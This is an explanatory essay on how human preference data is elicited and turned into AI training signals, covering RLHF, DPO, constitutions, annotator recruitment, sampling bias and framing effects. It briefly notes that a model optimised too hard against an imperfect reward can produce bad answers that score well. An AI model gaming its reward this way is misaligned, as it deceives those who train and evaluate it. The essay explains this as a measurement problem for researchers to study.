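# The Validity of Crowd and User-Research Methods for Eliciting Values to Train AI

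## How human answers become training data and what makes them valid

A language model is a program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, how a passage is likely to continue. Developers first train it on a very large body of writing, which gives it fluency and general knowledge, but it also reproduces the falsehoods and abuse in that writing. To turn the model into an assistant, developers need a record of how people want it to behave. They get it through elicitation, which here means any procedure that gets people to state or reveal what they prefer or value. The most common form is paying workers to compare answers, and others include surveys, interviews, field studies and public panels.

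People's answers are used to train a model in two main ways. People can judge individual responses, and an algorithm then generalises from their judgments. Or their views can go into a document about how the model should behave, which the developer trains the model to follow. Both methods depend on whether the answers measure what the developer thinks they measure. Survey researchers and psychologists worked on this problem long before chatbots existed.

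### From comparisons to a trained model

Developers call the first route reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Later systems followed the approach OpenAI used for InstructGPT in 2022. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through the work platform Upwork and the data vendor Scale AI (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). These annotators (people paid to rate, rank or label AI outputs) first wrote good answers themselves, and the team trained an existing model, GPT-3, to imitate those answers on about 13,000 prompts.

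Writing ideal answers is slow, and for qualities such as tone or tact no single answer is correct. So the annotators next ranked answers that the model had written, between four and nine for each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of four answers yields six pairwise comparisons, and a ranking of nine yields 36. Records of which answer people preferred in each pair are called preference data.

The team then fitted a reward model to these records. A reward model is usually a language model with its last layer replaced, so that it takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number, the reward, meant to indicate how much people would like the response. In the final step, which involved no labelling by annotators, the assistant answered about 31,000 further prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the assistant to make high-scoring answers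 more likely. The team also subtracted a penalty that grew as the assistant moved away from its starting point, because optimizing too strongly for an imperfect score can produce bad answers that score well.

The method succeeded by its own standard, since annotators preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

The link between choices and scores is a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If response A has reward r_A and response B has reward r_B, then

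P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Suppose A scores 3 and B scores 2. The difference is 1 and exp(−1) is about 0.37, so the formula predicts that A will get 1/1.37, or 73%, of choices. It predicts an even split when the difference is 0, and 88% for A when the difference is 2. To fit a reward model, the algorithm starts from the recorded choices instead and adjusts the model until its scores make those choices as probable as possible.

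Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that, under this formula, comparisons determine only the differences between rewards. Scores of 3 and 2 fit the data exactly as well as scores of −7 and −8, so the same kind of choice is recorded whether an annotator picks the better of two good answers or the less bad of two bad ones. Ouyang and colleagues had to fix the zero point by convention, and set it so that the annotators' own written answers had an average score of zero.

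Differences between scores also add up. If A scores 1 point higher than B and B scores 1 point higher than C, then A must score 2 points higher than C, which means people would choose A over C 88% of the time. But people may prefer A to B for its clarity, B to C for its warmth and C to A for its detail, and no set of single scores can represent this cycle. In *Lecture 8* of his RLHF course, Lambert lists this as one of several ways human preferences break the axioms that would justify a single number. Another is that preferences drift during and after labelling.

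The formula also uses one scale of rewards for everybody. Liu and colleagues describe this as an assumption that all annotators share the same preference mechanism. A common extension multiplies the reward difference by a reliability figure for each annotator. With a figure of 0.5, the 73% above falls to 62%. This suits annotators who are careless or less expert, but not those who pay close attention and want something else from the answer, so researchers have also built reward models with separate scores for separate people or groups.

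Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a popular variant without a separate reward model. If a model has been trained to the optimum against a reward, with a penalty for drifting from the starting model, the reward can be recovered from the trained model itself. Up to a term that cancels in any comparison, the reward of a response equals β × log(probability under the trained model / probability under the starting model), where β sets the strength of the penalty. If training doubles the probability of response A and leaves that of response B unchanged, the implied reward gap is β × log 2. DPO puts this expression into the Bradley-Terry formula and adjusts the language model directly until the recorded choices become likely. The procedure is simpler, but it uses the same preference data and assumes a single underlying score, so it does not correct for bad answers.

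### From written principles to a trained model

The other route is through a constitution or model specification, a written statement of how an AI should behave. In Constitutional AI, a method from the developer Anthropic, people choose the principles and a language model uses them to rank candidate responses in place of human annotators. Anthropic asked outside experts for feedback while writing a new constitution for its Claude models, which it published in January 2026. Claude uses this constitution to produce training material: conversations in which the constitution might be relevant, responses consistent with it, and rankings of possible responses.

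OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), any employee can propose changes, dozens have contributed text, and many revisions have followed public feedback. OpenAI says it gathers this feedback through forms, published criticism and efforts to collect democratic input. The company trains its models to follow the document and tests them against it. Developers have also experimented with letting members of the public choose the principles.

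Here human answers enter training as sentences, which anyone can read and dispute, unlike the weights of a reward model. But an instruction to avoid harm still requires an interpretation of harm. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, observes that the model draws this interpretation from its pretraining text, so people who agreed on the wording may not have agreed on how to apply it.

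### Where people still come in

By 2026, much AI training needs no human opinions, because a program can check whether a mathematical answer is correct or whether code passes its tests, and developers use the result as the reward. Lambert says developers turn to preferences when there is no right answer, such as when judging which poem is better, which explanation is clearer or which tone is kinder. OpenAI makes a related argument for keeping a detailed specification even as models grow more capable. It says intelligence can often replace rules in mathematics but does not settle how to trade off competing values.

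Human judgments therefore remain in the parts of training most concerned with values. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, name safety training, personalization and evaluation. People also write the constitutions and comment on drafts. Evaluation has become a business. Lambert reports that Arena, a company that grew out of a public website where visitors vote between two anonymous chatbots, reached annualized revenue of about $100 million within roughly eight months of starting to sell such comparisons to firms.

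### What it takes for an answer to be valid

A developer might ask annotators which of two replies is more "helpful". Helpfulness is a construct, the thing a question is meant to measure. Nobody can observe it directly, the way one can count the words in a reply, so the developer has to infer it from something visible, such as which reply an annotator clicks.

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, break this inference into steps that social scientists treat separately. The researcher starts with a broad idea that has many meanings, narrows it to an explicit definition, builds an instrument to capture that definition, and uses the instrument to take measurements. In annotation, the instrument includes the written guidelines, the choice of annotators and the rule for combining their answers. A developer might define a "helpful" reply as one that lets the user finish the task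 without asking again, and the guidelines would then have to explain how an annotator can tell. If the developer asks for ratings of helpfulness without defining it, each annotator has to supply their own definition.

Coyne distinguishes several jobs that annotators may be doing. They may be extending the judgment of the company's own researchers to cases the researchers have no time for, or providing evidence about facts or about what a community thinks. They may also be exercising authority as representatives of the public, in which case their decision counts because of who they are. The InstructGPT team said it was aligning the model to its own researchers' preferences, and it wrote instructions and answered questions accordingly. Anthropic's researchers, in a paper from the same year, mostly let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. A click therefore means different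 things in the two projects, and judging whether it is a good measure requires knowing which meaning the developer intended.

Validity is the degree to which answers measure the construct they are taken to measure. If annotators click on the reply that would help the user more, their clicks are a valid measure of helpfulness, but if they click on the one that sounds more confident, the clicks are valid only to the extent that confident replies are more helpful. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, stress that validity comes in degrees and needs several kinds of evidence: whether the measure covers the whole construct, whether it agrees with other sound measures of the same thing, and whether it predicts what it should. In their example from American health care, software meant to find the patients with the greatest medical needs used the cost of care as a proxy for need.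 Because Black patients had less access to care, less was spent on them at the same level of need, and they made up only 18% of the patients one such model selected for extra help.

Reliability is the degree to which repeating a measurement gives the same result. An annotator who calls a reply helpful on Monday and unhelpful on Friday, with nothing else changed, is unreliable. Developers more often check whether different annotators agree. In the InstructGPT project, annotators who produced the training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and those in a separate group agreed 77.3% of the time. Two people choosing at random between two replies would agree half the time. Ouyang and colleagues considered these rates quite high for such a complex task. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) cites a review that found no agreement statistics in most methodology sections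 of major RLHF papers.

A measure can be reliable and still invalid. For example, a user asks how long to boil an egg. Reply A is one correct sentence. Reply B has the same sentence in the middle of four paragraphs about the history of eggs. A would serve the user better, but the annotators aren't cooking and habitually treat length as a sign of effort, so 90 out of 100 choose B. The developer repeats the exercise a month later and gets the same result. Agreement is high and the result is stable over time. The reward model learns to score B about 2.2 points above A, the difference that corresponds to 90%, but that difference comes entirely from length.

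More annotators would not correct an error that they all share. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) treats random errors as a matter of reliability and systematic errors as a matter of validity. Averaging cancels random errors because they vary in direction. A shared habit shifts everyone's answers in the same direction, so a larger sample only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity.

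A question has measurement invariance when it means the same thing to different groups of people. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one annotator may take to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third actionable. Suppose a user has just lost a job, and one reply lists steps for claiming benefits while the other offers sympathy. If 80% of annotators who read "helpful" as "practical" choose the list, and 20% of an equally large group who read it as "kind" do, the pooled choices split evenly. The reward model then gives the two replies equal scores, although hardly anyone judged them equal. Repeating the question would not reveal the problem, because each annotator may answer consistently. The developer also cannot conclude that the groups want different things from a chatbot, because they interpreted the question differently. *Moral Foundations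 Questionnaire and Moral Foundations Sacredness Scale*, a psychological study of two Dutch-language questionnaires on moral values, likewise explains that differences between groups cannot be interpreted unambiguously without invariance.

Sampling error is the chance difference between the people a developer asked and the population they were drawn from. If 60 of 100 randomly chosen annotators find a reply helpful, the figure for the whole population is probably within about 10 percentage points of 60%. With 1,000 annotators, the margin shrinks to about 3 points. Sampling error is the easiest of the problems to reduce, though it requires paying more annotators. The margin doesn't include errors from drawing on the wrong population or asking a poor question.

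### Three assumptions in the pipeline

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that ordinary RLHF practice rests on three assumptions: that each person has a preference about the responses, that the annotation task captures this preference, and that aggregation recovers the true signal when annotators disagree. They think these assumptions hold to varying degrees. When the criterion is clear, people's views are stable and the interface does not distort them, disagreement is mostly random error and averaging recovers the true signal. Many comparisons between a plainly good answer and a plainly bad one probably meet these conditions, but contested questions of value are less likely to.

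Researchers cannot easily tell from the data alone whether people have a preference, because annotators who are required to choose will do so even without one. A click from someone with no opinion, or with one formed on the spot, looks the same as a click from someone with a settled view.

A task can fail to capture the preference it is meant to measure, even when annotators are careful. Ouyang and colleagues noted that their annotators had not written the prompts and had to guess what the users who wrote them wanted. For a time, the researchers also asked annotators whether an output was potentially harmful, but they dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how someone might use the text. They replaced it with narrower questions, such as whether the output contained violent content or denigrated a protected class. These are easier to answer consistently, but each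 covers only part of what people mean by harm.

Whether combining annotators' answers produces a valid result depends on what the answers are meant to measure. If annotators stand in for the company's researchers, a dissenting vote is a mistake, and using the majority label removes it. If they are meant to show what a population thinks, a 60 to 40 split is itself the finding. Coyne argues that the developer should then pass the proportion on to the reward model rather than treat low agreement as a sign of poor work.

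## Who is in the annotator pool

The annotator pool is the set of people from whom a developer draws annotators. If annotators are meant to show what a population thinks, the value of their answers depends on how they were recruited. Developers rarely draw the pool at random from the people who will use a model, and most of its members joined because they wanted the work.

### How people get into the pool

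Open work platforms let people with an account pick up small paid tasks. Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk) supplied annotators to several early projects, but Amazon closed it permanently on September 30, 2026. Prolific recruits participants for academic studies and increasingly for AI work. Data vendors such as Scale AI and Surge AI find and manage workers for developers. Polling companies such as YouGov keep large lists of volunteers, called opt-in panels, and pick samples from them that resemble a population.

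Developers have turned to better-qualified people for harder tasks. *WebGPT* (2021) describes how OpenAI trained a model to answer questions by searching the web, using contractors who usually had at least an undergraduate degree because the work was difficult. Vendors now also recruit doctors, lawyers and programmers to judge answers in their own fields. A doctor can tell whether a diagnosis is right, which most crowdworkers can't. But medical training gives less reason to prefer a doctor's view of how blunt a chatbot should be with a dying patient. A pool of professionals is also richer and more educated than the public.

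An annotator pool can miss or lose people at several points. Coverage error arises when part of the population could never have entered, for example because they have no internet access or don't read English. Self-selection occurs among those who could enter, since only some register and only some of those take a given task. *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* (2023) reports a survey filled by the first 207 workers to see it, which favoured people who were often on the platform or quick to accept tasks. Dropout removes people who start and then leave. If a task involves rating violent text, the annotators who find it most disturbing may quit first, and the remaining ratings would make the text look milder than it is. These errors need different remedies. Translating a task into Hindi improves coverage, for example, but doesn't remove self-selection,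 because Hindi speakers without time for the task still won't take it.

Developers also select people deliberately. According to *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of what AI developers disclose, the screening test for InstructGPT mainly checked whether candidates agreed with the researchers about which text was sensitive and which answers were better. This suits a project in which annotators extend the researchers' judgment, but it excludes people who see things differently. The test doesn't seem to explain why InstructGPT's annotators agreed with each other so often, though, because Ouyang and colleagues also hired a separate group who never took it, and they agreed slightly more often.

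### The pools behind actual models

The early pools were very small. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an OpenAI paper that preceded InstructGPT, includes a voluntary survey of 21 annotators, who were disproportionately White and American. About three quarters of InstructGPT's annotators were under 35, and 90% had an undergraduate or master's degree.

A few annotators often did much of the work. WebGPT had 56 contractors, and the five most active provided about half the data. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes a core group of about 30 workers, roughly half from MTurk and half from Upwork. The MTurk workers usually produced 80–85% of the group's weekly comparisons because they took on more work and were paid per task, which rewarded speed. If every comparison has equal weight in training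 a reward model, the fastest annotators influence it most.

Later commercial disclosures give less detail. *Decoding Alignment* found no further information about annotators for GPT-4 or the work that followed it. The more detailed descriptions come from datasets published by researchers.

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people through Prolific in late 2023 for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* and paid them £9 an hour. In Britain and the United States, they used samples of about 300 people matched to the census on age, gender and ethnicity. Prolific's workers elsewhere are concentrated in Europe and North America, so the team ran 33 country studies, with quotas that gave world regions similar numbers of participants. Participants described their values, then talked to AI models about subjects they chose and rated the replies. They were born in 75 countries, but were still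 disproportionately White, Western and educated, and all of them spoke English. The two matched samples also differed somewhat from census figures.

Kirk and colleagues used these ratings to test whether it matters who is asked, and found that it changed how the 21 models ranked. Compared with the overall ranking, one model fell four places among Americans and another rose seven among participants in Africa, although rankings from as few as 100 people were noisy. They also simulated having a small group choose one model for everyone. Groups of only American men tended to choose models that suited the whole American sample less well than mixed groups' choices did. Groups of 100 White Americans chose slightly better for the sample as a whole than representative groups of 100, but worse for non-White participants, so a good average result can hide a loss to a minority.

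For Meta's Community Alignment dataset, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*) hired 3,603 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India through a labelling platform, at $28 to $90 an hour depending on education and country. Two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. A subset of 2,215 annotators is balanced on age, gender and ethnicity, but the team reserves the word "representative" for a separate YouGov survey of 15,000 people, which also matched each country's population on education and region.

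### What self-selection does to a large sample

Balancing a pool by age or country leaves self-selection within each group untouched. The statistician Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derived a formula for the resulting error:

error = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

The error is the average answer among respondents minus the average in the whole population. The fraction of the population that responds is f. The standard deviation σ measures how much answers vary across the population. The correlation between responding and the answer, ρ, is positive if people with higher answers are more likely to respond, and zero if the two are unrelated. The formula is an algebraic identity, so it holds for any sample, random or not.

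Suppose 80,000 people volunteer out of a population of 100 million, a sample about as large as Anthropic's 80,508 interviews. Then f is 0.0008 and √((1−f)/f) is about 35. If ρ is 0.01, the error is 0.35 standard deviations. A random sample of n people has a typical error of σ/√n, so the 80,000 volunteers give an estimate about as accurate as one from 8 people chosen at random. If ρ is 0.001, the error is a tenth as large and the equivalent random sample is about 800.

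Even a correlation of 0.01 can reflect a large difference in who volunteers. If the population is evenly split on a yes-or-no question, the standard deviation is 0.5, so the error is about 18 percentage points and 68% of the volunteers answer yes. This would happen if 11 in 10,000 people on the "yes" side volunteered, against 5 in 10,000 on the "no" side. People who like chatbots could easily be twice as likely as people who dislike them to volunteer for a study of chatbots. With a correlation of 0.001, the rates would be 8.3 and 7.7 in 10,000, and the error would be under 2 points.

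If people on the "yes" side were twice as likely to volunteer, samples of 80 and 80,000 would be equally biased on average. But the usual formula gives a wide margin of error for 80 answers and a margin of about 0.3 points for 80,000. As a biased sample grows, researchers therefore become more confident in a wrong answer, which Meng calls the big data paradox.

Elections provide a test because the votes are eventually counted. Using a large survey from the 2016 American presidential election, Meng estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between responding and supporting Donald Trump. At that level, answers from 2.3 million people, 1% of eligible voters, would estimate his support about as accurately as a random sample of 400. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (Chooi, 2026) repeated the analysis for 2024 with a survey of 60,000 people. YouGov had picked them from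 its panel to resemble a random sample of American adults on traits such as gender and race. Before any weighting, the correlation was still −0.0030 among people confirmed to have voted. State samples ranged from 85 to 4,222 respondents, but each estimated Trump's vote only as accurately as a random sample of 12 to 22 would.

The same thing happened in Indian vaccination surveys in 2021, where official records gave the true rate. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* found that a survey with a median of 25,000 respondents overestimated uptake by 37 percentage points on average. A smaller survey of about 2,700 was off by 14 points.

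Meng's formula describes only errors in who responds and assumes that the answers can be trusted. *Big data, big problems* (2021) objects that the correlation becomes hard to interpret when people misreport, because it then combines errors from false answers with errors from missing people. AI developers have a more basic problem because they usually can't calculate the correlation at all. For example, no official count exists of how many people want a chatbot to offer moral advice. Chooi could more than halve the typical error in the 2024 state estimates by using the correlation from 2016, but a developer who reweights a pool seldom has a known past error to use in this way.

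Self-selection matters less when people's reasons for volunteering have little to do with how they answer. Eager and reluctant workers probably agree about which of two summaries gets a date wrong, but they are less likely to agree about how much people should rely on AI.

### How much demographics matter

Studies of group differences in ratings seem to conflict. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, asked 1,095 Prolific workers in the United States and Germany to rate AI responses for toxicity, helpfulness and three other qualities. Men rated the responses 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did. But the researchers tested for differences by gender, age, politics and ethnicity on each of the five qualities, and found significant ones in only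 7 of the 20 combinations. They also used prompts about gender and a model without safety filtering, which probably made disagreement more likely than it would be with ordinary requests.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, found that annotators' demographics explained little of the variation in their offensiveness labels in three datasets where many people judged the same texts. No single trait accounted for more than 6.2% of the variation in labels for a given text. Annotators from the same group agreed about as often as annotators from different groups, with a gap of at most 3.1 percentage points.

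Both sets of results can be true. Suppose 60% of women and 50% of men find a text offensive, and half the annotators are women. A survey of a few thousand people would easily detect the 10-point gap, but gender would explain only 1% of the variation in individual answers. Two annotators of the same gender would agree 51% of the time on average, and two of different genders 50% of the time. Even a trait that explained only 6.2% of the variation could correspond to a gap of about 25 points between two equal-sized groups.

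Group membership is a poor guide to an individual's judgment. Wang and colleagues treat each judgment as the sum of a general reaction to the text, a shift associated with the person's demographic profile, and a remainder specific to that person. The remainder is usually much larger than the shift in one person's answer, but averaging over many people largely cancels the remainders and reveals the shift. When the team gave language models the annotators' demographic profiles, the models predicted individual labels little or no better, but estimated group and population averages more accurately.

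People within a group disagree a great deal. Ali and colleagues measured agreement about toxicity within six groups and found scores between 0.33 and 0.44, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Lai, Urbinati and colleagues (2026) found in *The Ghost Annotator* that annotators departed from the majority label between 26% and 47% of the time in four content-moderation datasets covering hate speech, violence and similar material. A developer who adds one conservative or one Black annotator to a pool therefore learns very little about what conservatives or Black people think.

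Demographic balance still matters when the developer wants a population average, and Ali and colleagues found that models fine-tuned on different groups' ratings behaved differently. But its effect on a single average can be modest. In the example above, a pool that was 80% men would rate the text offensive 52% of the time instead of 55%, an error of 3 points, compared with the 18-point error from self-selection in the earlier example. Matching on age, gender and ethnicity reduces self-selection bias only to the extent that those traits are related to people's reasons for volunteering, and the 2024 election survey suggests that much of the bias can remain.

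### Careless, fraudulent and AI-written answers

Even a well-chosen pool is no use if the answers don't come from its members. Some workers click without reading, and others lie about who they are. The survey researcher Leib Litman found online groups that shared advice on getting into paid surveys, and posts offering MTurk worker identities for sale. He concluded that many apparent bots were people abroad with little English who were trying to earn money, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*.

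Chatbots then let workers produce fluent answers without effort. An early study estimated that 33–46% of MTurk workers used a language model for a summarization task, a kind of work for which they are especially likely to use one. *Detecting the Use of Generative AI in Crowdsourced Surveys* (2025) classified about 31% of answers in surveys since 2022 as AI-written. It used language models to detect AI text, and such detectors make many mistakes, particularly on short answers.

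The most widely discussed warning came from the political scientist Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*. He built an AI agent that completed surveys by itself, gave coherent answers and passed 99.8% of standard attention checks. He argued that researchers could no longer assume a coherent response came from a human. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) replied that this and two follow-up articles overstated the case and treated separate risks as one. One member of that group works for Prolific, which has a commercial interest in the answer. Westwood's experiment showed that such fraud was possible but could not measure how often it happened.

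Later measurements of AI use differ widely between platforms. For *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran a privacy survey with 250 people in mid-2025 and looked for signs of AI use, such as pasted text. They suspected AI-written answers from under 10% of participants on Prolific and over 80% on MTurk. None of the 50 Prolific participants asked to avoid AI appeared to have used it. Disabling copy and paste on MTurk reduced suspected AI use but also lowered answer quality.

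Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, tested for AI agents that complete whole surveys. Of 211 people who took the tests in person, 2.4% failed. Across seven online platforms, the failure rate ranged from 6% on Prolific, which was not significantly different from the in-person rate, to 41% on MTurk. One specially built agent escaped detection, but its designer knew all the tests in advance, and completing each $1 survey cost $6.23. The suspect answers also changed the results. MTurk respondents rated using AI to complete surveys as much more ethical than the in-person group did, but the difference was no longer significant once the researchers removed respondents who had failed a test.

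The most direct evidence on workers who consult a chatbot comes from *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), which matched the donated ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers to 712,930 study submissions made between December 2022 and February 2026. Although 68% of these workers had used ChatGPT on a study at least once, only 1% of submissions involved it, and the rate did not detectably rise over the period. The true rate of AI use could be higher because most of the donors also used other AI services, though the rate across Prolific as a whole could be lower because the study included only weekly ChatGPT users.

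An overall 1% rate of AI assistance is reassuring for a study with thousands of participants, but may be less so for preference data. More than half of the assisted submissions used AI for a subjective answer, such as an attitude or preference, and so gave a chatbot's answer as a person's. About half involved choices, ratings or other short fixed answers, and Prolific's optional AI detector screens only open-ended questions. Workers also risked little by using AI, since researchers approved 99.6% of assisted submissions for payment, including all 60 that had a recorded payment decision and instructions clearly prohibiting AI.

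The misuse was also concentrated, with 5% of the workers responsible for 64% of assisted submissions. Sehgal and colleagues therefore recommend that platforms track the quality of each worker's answers across studies, as well as checking individual responses. Concentrated misuse is more dangerous in a small pool. If one of WebGPT's five busiest contractors had used a chatbot to do the work, it could have produced around a tenth of the project's supposedly human data.

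## What the wording, the scale and the options on offer do to answers

Even when annotators are real people who read carefully and answer honestly, their answers depend on how the developer asks the question. Wording or presentation can change their answers even when the substance stays the same, which is called a framing effect. The options also matter, because people can choose only among the answers they see.

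### Findings from survey research

Survey researchers detect these effects with split-ballot experiments. They divide a sample into random halves, give each half a different version of a question and compare the answers. The two halves should hold similar views, so any large difference in their answers must come from the question. With 500 people in each half and opinion about evenly divided, chance rarely produces a gap of more than 6 percentage points. The comparison can't show which wording measures people's views better.

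In an early example, published in 1941, Donald Rugg compared two questions about public speeches against democracy. Asked whether the United States should allow such speeches, 62% of Americans said no. Asked whether it should forbid them, only 46% said yes, although the two answers seem to call for the same policy.

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found a larger effect in 1981 by describing the same outcomes as gains or as losses. They asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. In one version, 72% preferred saving 200 people for certain to a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. The other version described the same certain option as 400 people dying, and only 22% chose it.

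Earlier questions can change the answers to later ones. In 1948, 36% of Americans said the United States should admit communist reporters when asked that first. The figure was 73% when the question followed one about whether Russia should admit American reporters.

Some people also tend to agree with whatever statement they read, which survey researchers call acquiescence. In the 1970s, the sociologists Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser found that about 60% of one group agreed that individuals were more to blame than social conditions for crime, while 57% of a matching group agreed with the reverse. The two figures total 117%, so at least about 17% of the population would apparently have agreed with whichever statement they were given. Schuman and Presser also found that when a "don't know" option was explicitly offered, typically an additional 20% or so of the sample chose it, most of whom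 would pick a side without it.

Even the numbers on a rating scale can influence answers. Norbert Schwarz and colleagues asked Germans to rate their success in life on an 11-point scale. When the scale ran from 0 to 10, 34% of people placed themselves at the midpoint or below, compared with only 13% when it ran from −5 to 5. People apparently took the lowest point to mean a lack of success when it was labelled 0, and outright failure when it was labelled −5.

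In preference annotation, developers normally ask which response is better, not which is worse. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) cites research suggesting that people choosing which of two holidays they would prefer tend to pick the one with more good features, while people choosing which to cancel tend to pick the one with more bad features. A holiday with both great attractions and serious drawbacks can therefore be picked in both cases. The paper suggests that asking only for the better response may make reward models less sensitive to differences among bad responses, which matter most for safety training. Testing this would require training reward models on answers to both kinds of question.

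Order matters in labelling too. An annotator for *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) noticed that texts seemed more objective after a run of highly subjective ones. That is one person's impression, but the paper cites similar effects in ratings of emotional intensity, product reviews and hate speech. Wording may matter as well. In a survey of just 15 people for *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), rewording two harm prompts shifted average ratings by about 18 points on a 100-point scale.

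### The annotation-sensitivity experiment

In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) tested whether the layout of a labelling task affects the models trained on the labels. They recruited 917 Americans through Prolific and randomly assigned each to one of five versions of the task, which differed only in how they arranged the two questions, one about hate speech and one about offensive language. All annotators read the same definitions and examples of both, then labelled up to 50 tweets from a set of 3,000. Three people labelled each tweet in each version.

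| Version | Arrangement of the task | Offensive language | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Both labels on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| B | Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| C | Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| D | All tweets for hate speech, then all again for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| E | All tweets for offensive language, then all again for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

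The arrangement of the labels alone changed the share of tweets labelled offensive by up to 7.4 points and the share labelled hateful by up to 6.7. Annotators used each label least often when both appeared on one screen. Kern and colleagues suspect that this layout is the most common in practice because it needs the fewest clicks. Some annotators may have ticked one box and moved on, or seeing the categories side by side may have made them distinguish too sharply between the two. The team could not separate these explanations, partly because the hate speech button always came first.

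Annotators who went through all the tweets twice applied each label less often when it came in the second round. Fatigue is a plausible reason, but the experiment did not test it.

The team then trained separate classifiers on the labels from each version, using BERT, a small language model that researchers often adapt for sorting text. They trained it on 2,250 of the tweets, repeated the training ten times, and tested it on the remaining 750 tweets, using labels from all five versions. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of a classifier's accuracy on tweets that have the label and its accuracy on tweets that don't. It ranged from 77.2% to 80.2% for offensive language, with the single-screen version lowest, and from 68.1% to 70.4% for hate speech.

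Those gaps are small, but the classifiers also disagreed about which tweets were offensive. On a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect agreement), classifiers trained on versions B to E agreed with one another at 0.86 to 0.90. The classifier trained on single-screen labels agreed with the others at only 0.68 to 0.75. But classifiers did no better on test labels from their own version than on labels from other versions, which makes it less likely that the classifiers learned a distinct concept of offensiveness from each version.

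The choice of tweets probably made the effects larger. Kern and colleagues deliberately included many that earlier annotators had disagreed about, and only about 36% of the 3,000 had received a unanimous label. A random set would contain more clear cases, where layout can have less effect. The experiment trained classifiers, so a developer can't assume effects of the same size in a reward model trained on comparisons.

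Later work supports the general finding but does not repeat the experiment exactly. *Activating the Annotator* (2026) compared an ordinary labelling task with one designed to draw on annotators' own experience. Harm ratings averaged 3.12 among the 60 people who did the redesigned task and 2.78 among the 44 who did the ordinary one. Ratings of each item also varied more in the redesigned task, although it collected more ratings per item, which tends to increase the measured variation slightly.

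Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, had seven language models label the same 3,000 tweets for offensive language and hate speech. The team varied whether the models labelled the two together, whether they saw tweets singly or in groups of six, and whether they had to state their confidence. This gave 12 task designs, and the team ran each model through every design three times. The study bears on Constitutional AI and similar methods, which replace annotators with a model.

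The models were consistent when they repeated the same task, with median agreement of 0.91 on a scale with the same end points, but median agreement fell to 0.76 when the design changed. Across all combinations of model and design, the share of tweets labelled hateful ranged from 14.5% to 53.0%. Consistency on a repeated task is therefore weak evidence that another reasonable design would give the same answer.

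The models were also more sensitive to design than people. Among designs that did not ask for confidence, the share of tweets labeled offensive had a standard deviation of 4.6 points for the models and 3.3 points across the five versions shown to people. For hate speech, the figures were 5.1 and 2.7 points. The human and model designs were not identical, so this comparison is approximate. Asking about both labels together reduced offensive-language labels by 6.0 points among people but increased them by 2.7 points among models. A developer who replaces annotators with a model therefore can't rely on a layout that worked well with people.

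### Forced choices in the Moral Machine

A question can also leave out the answer that people would most like to give. The Moral Machine website collected about 40 million decisions from over 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories. Visitors saw pairs of accidents in which a driverless car could not save everyone, and chose whom the car should spare. The groups at risk differed in several ways at once, such as age, number and social status. The researchers used conjoint analysis, a statistical method that estimates the weight of each characteristic from many choices. They found that people strongly preferred to save more people and younger people, and also favored women and people of high status.

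Visitors could not say that the car should ignore a characteristic. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, argued that this design had created an apparent preference for inequality. They ran a split-ballot experiment with 2,352 people in the United States and Britain, and asked about one characteristic at a time. In half the experiment, participants had to choose which group the car should kill to save the other. In the other half, participants could also choose to treat the lives of both groups equally.

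When forced to choose between men and women, 87.7% of participants saved women, but 97.9% chose equal treatment when it was an option. About 80% also chose to treat children and elderly people equally. The main exception was the number of lives, where most people still wanted the car to save the larger group.

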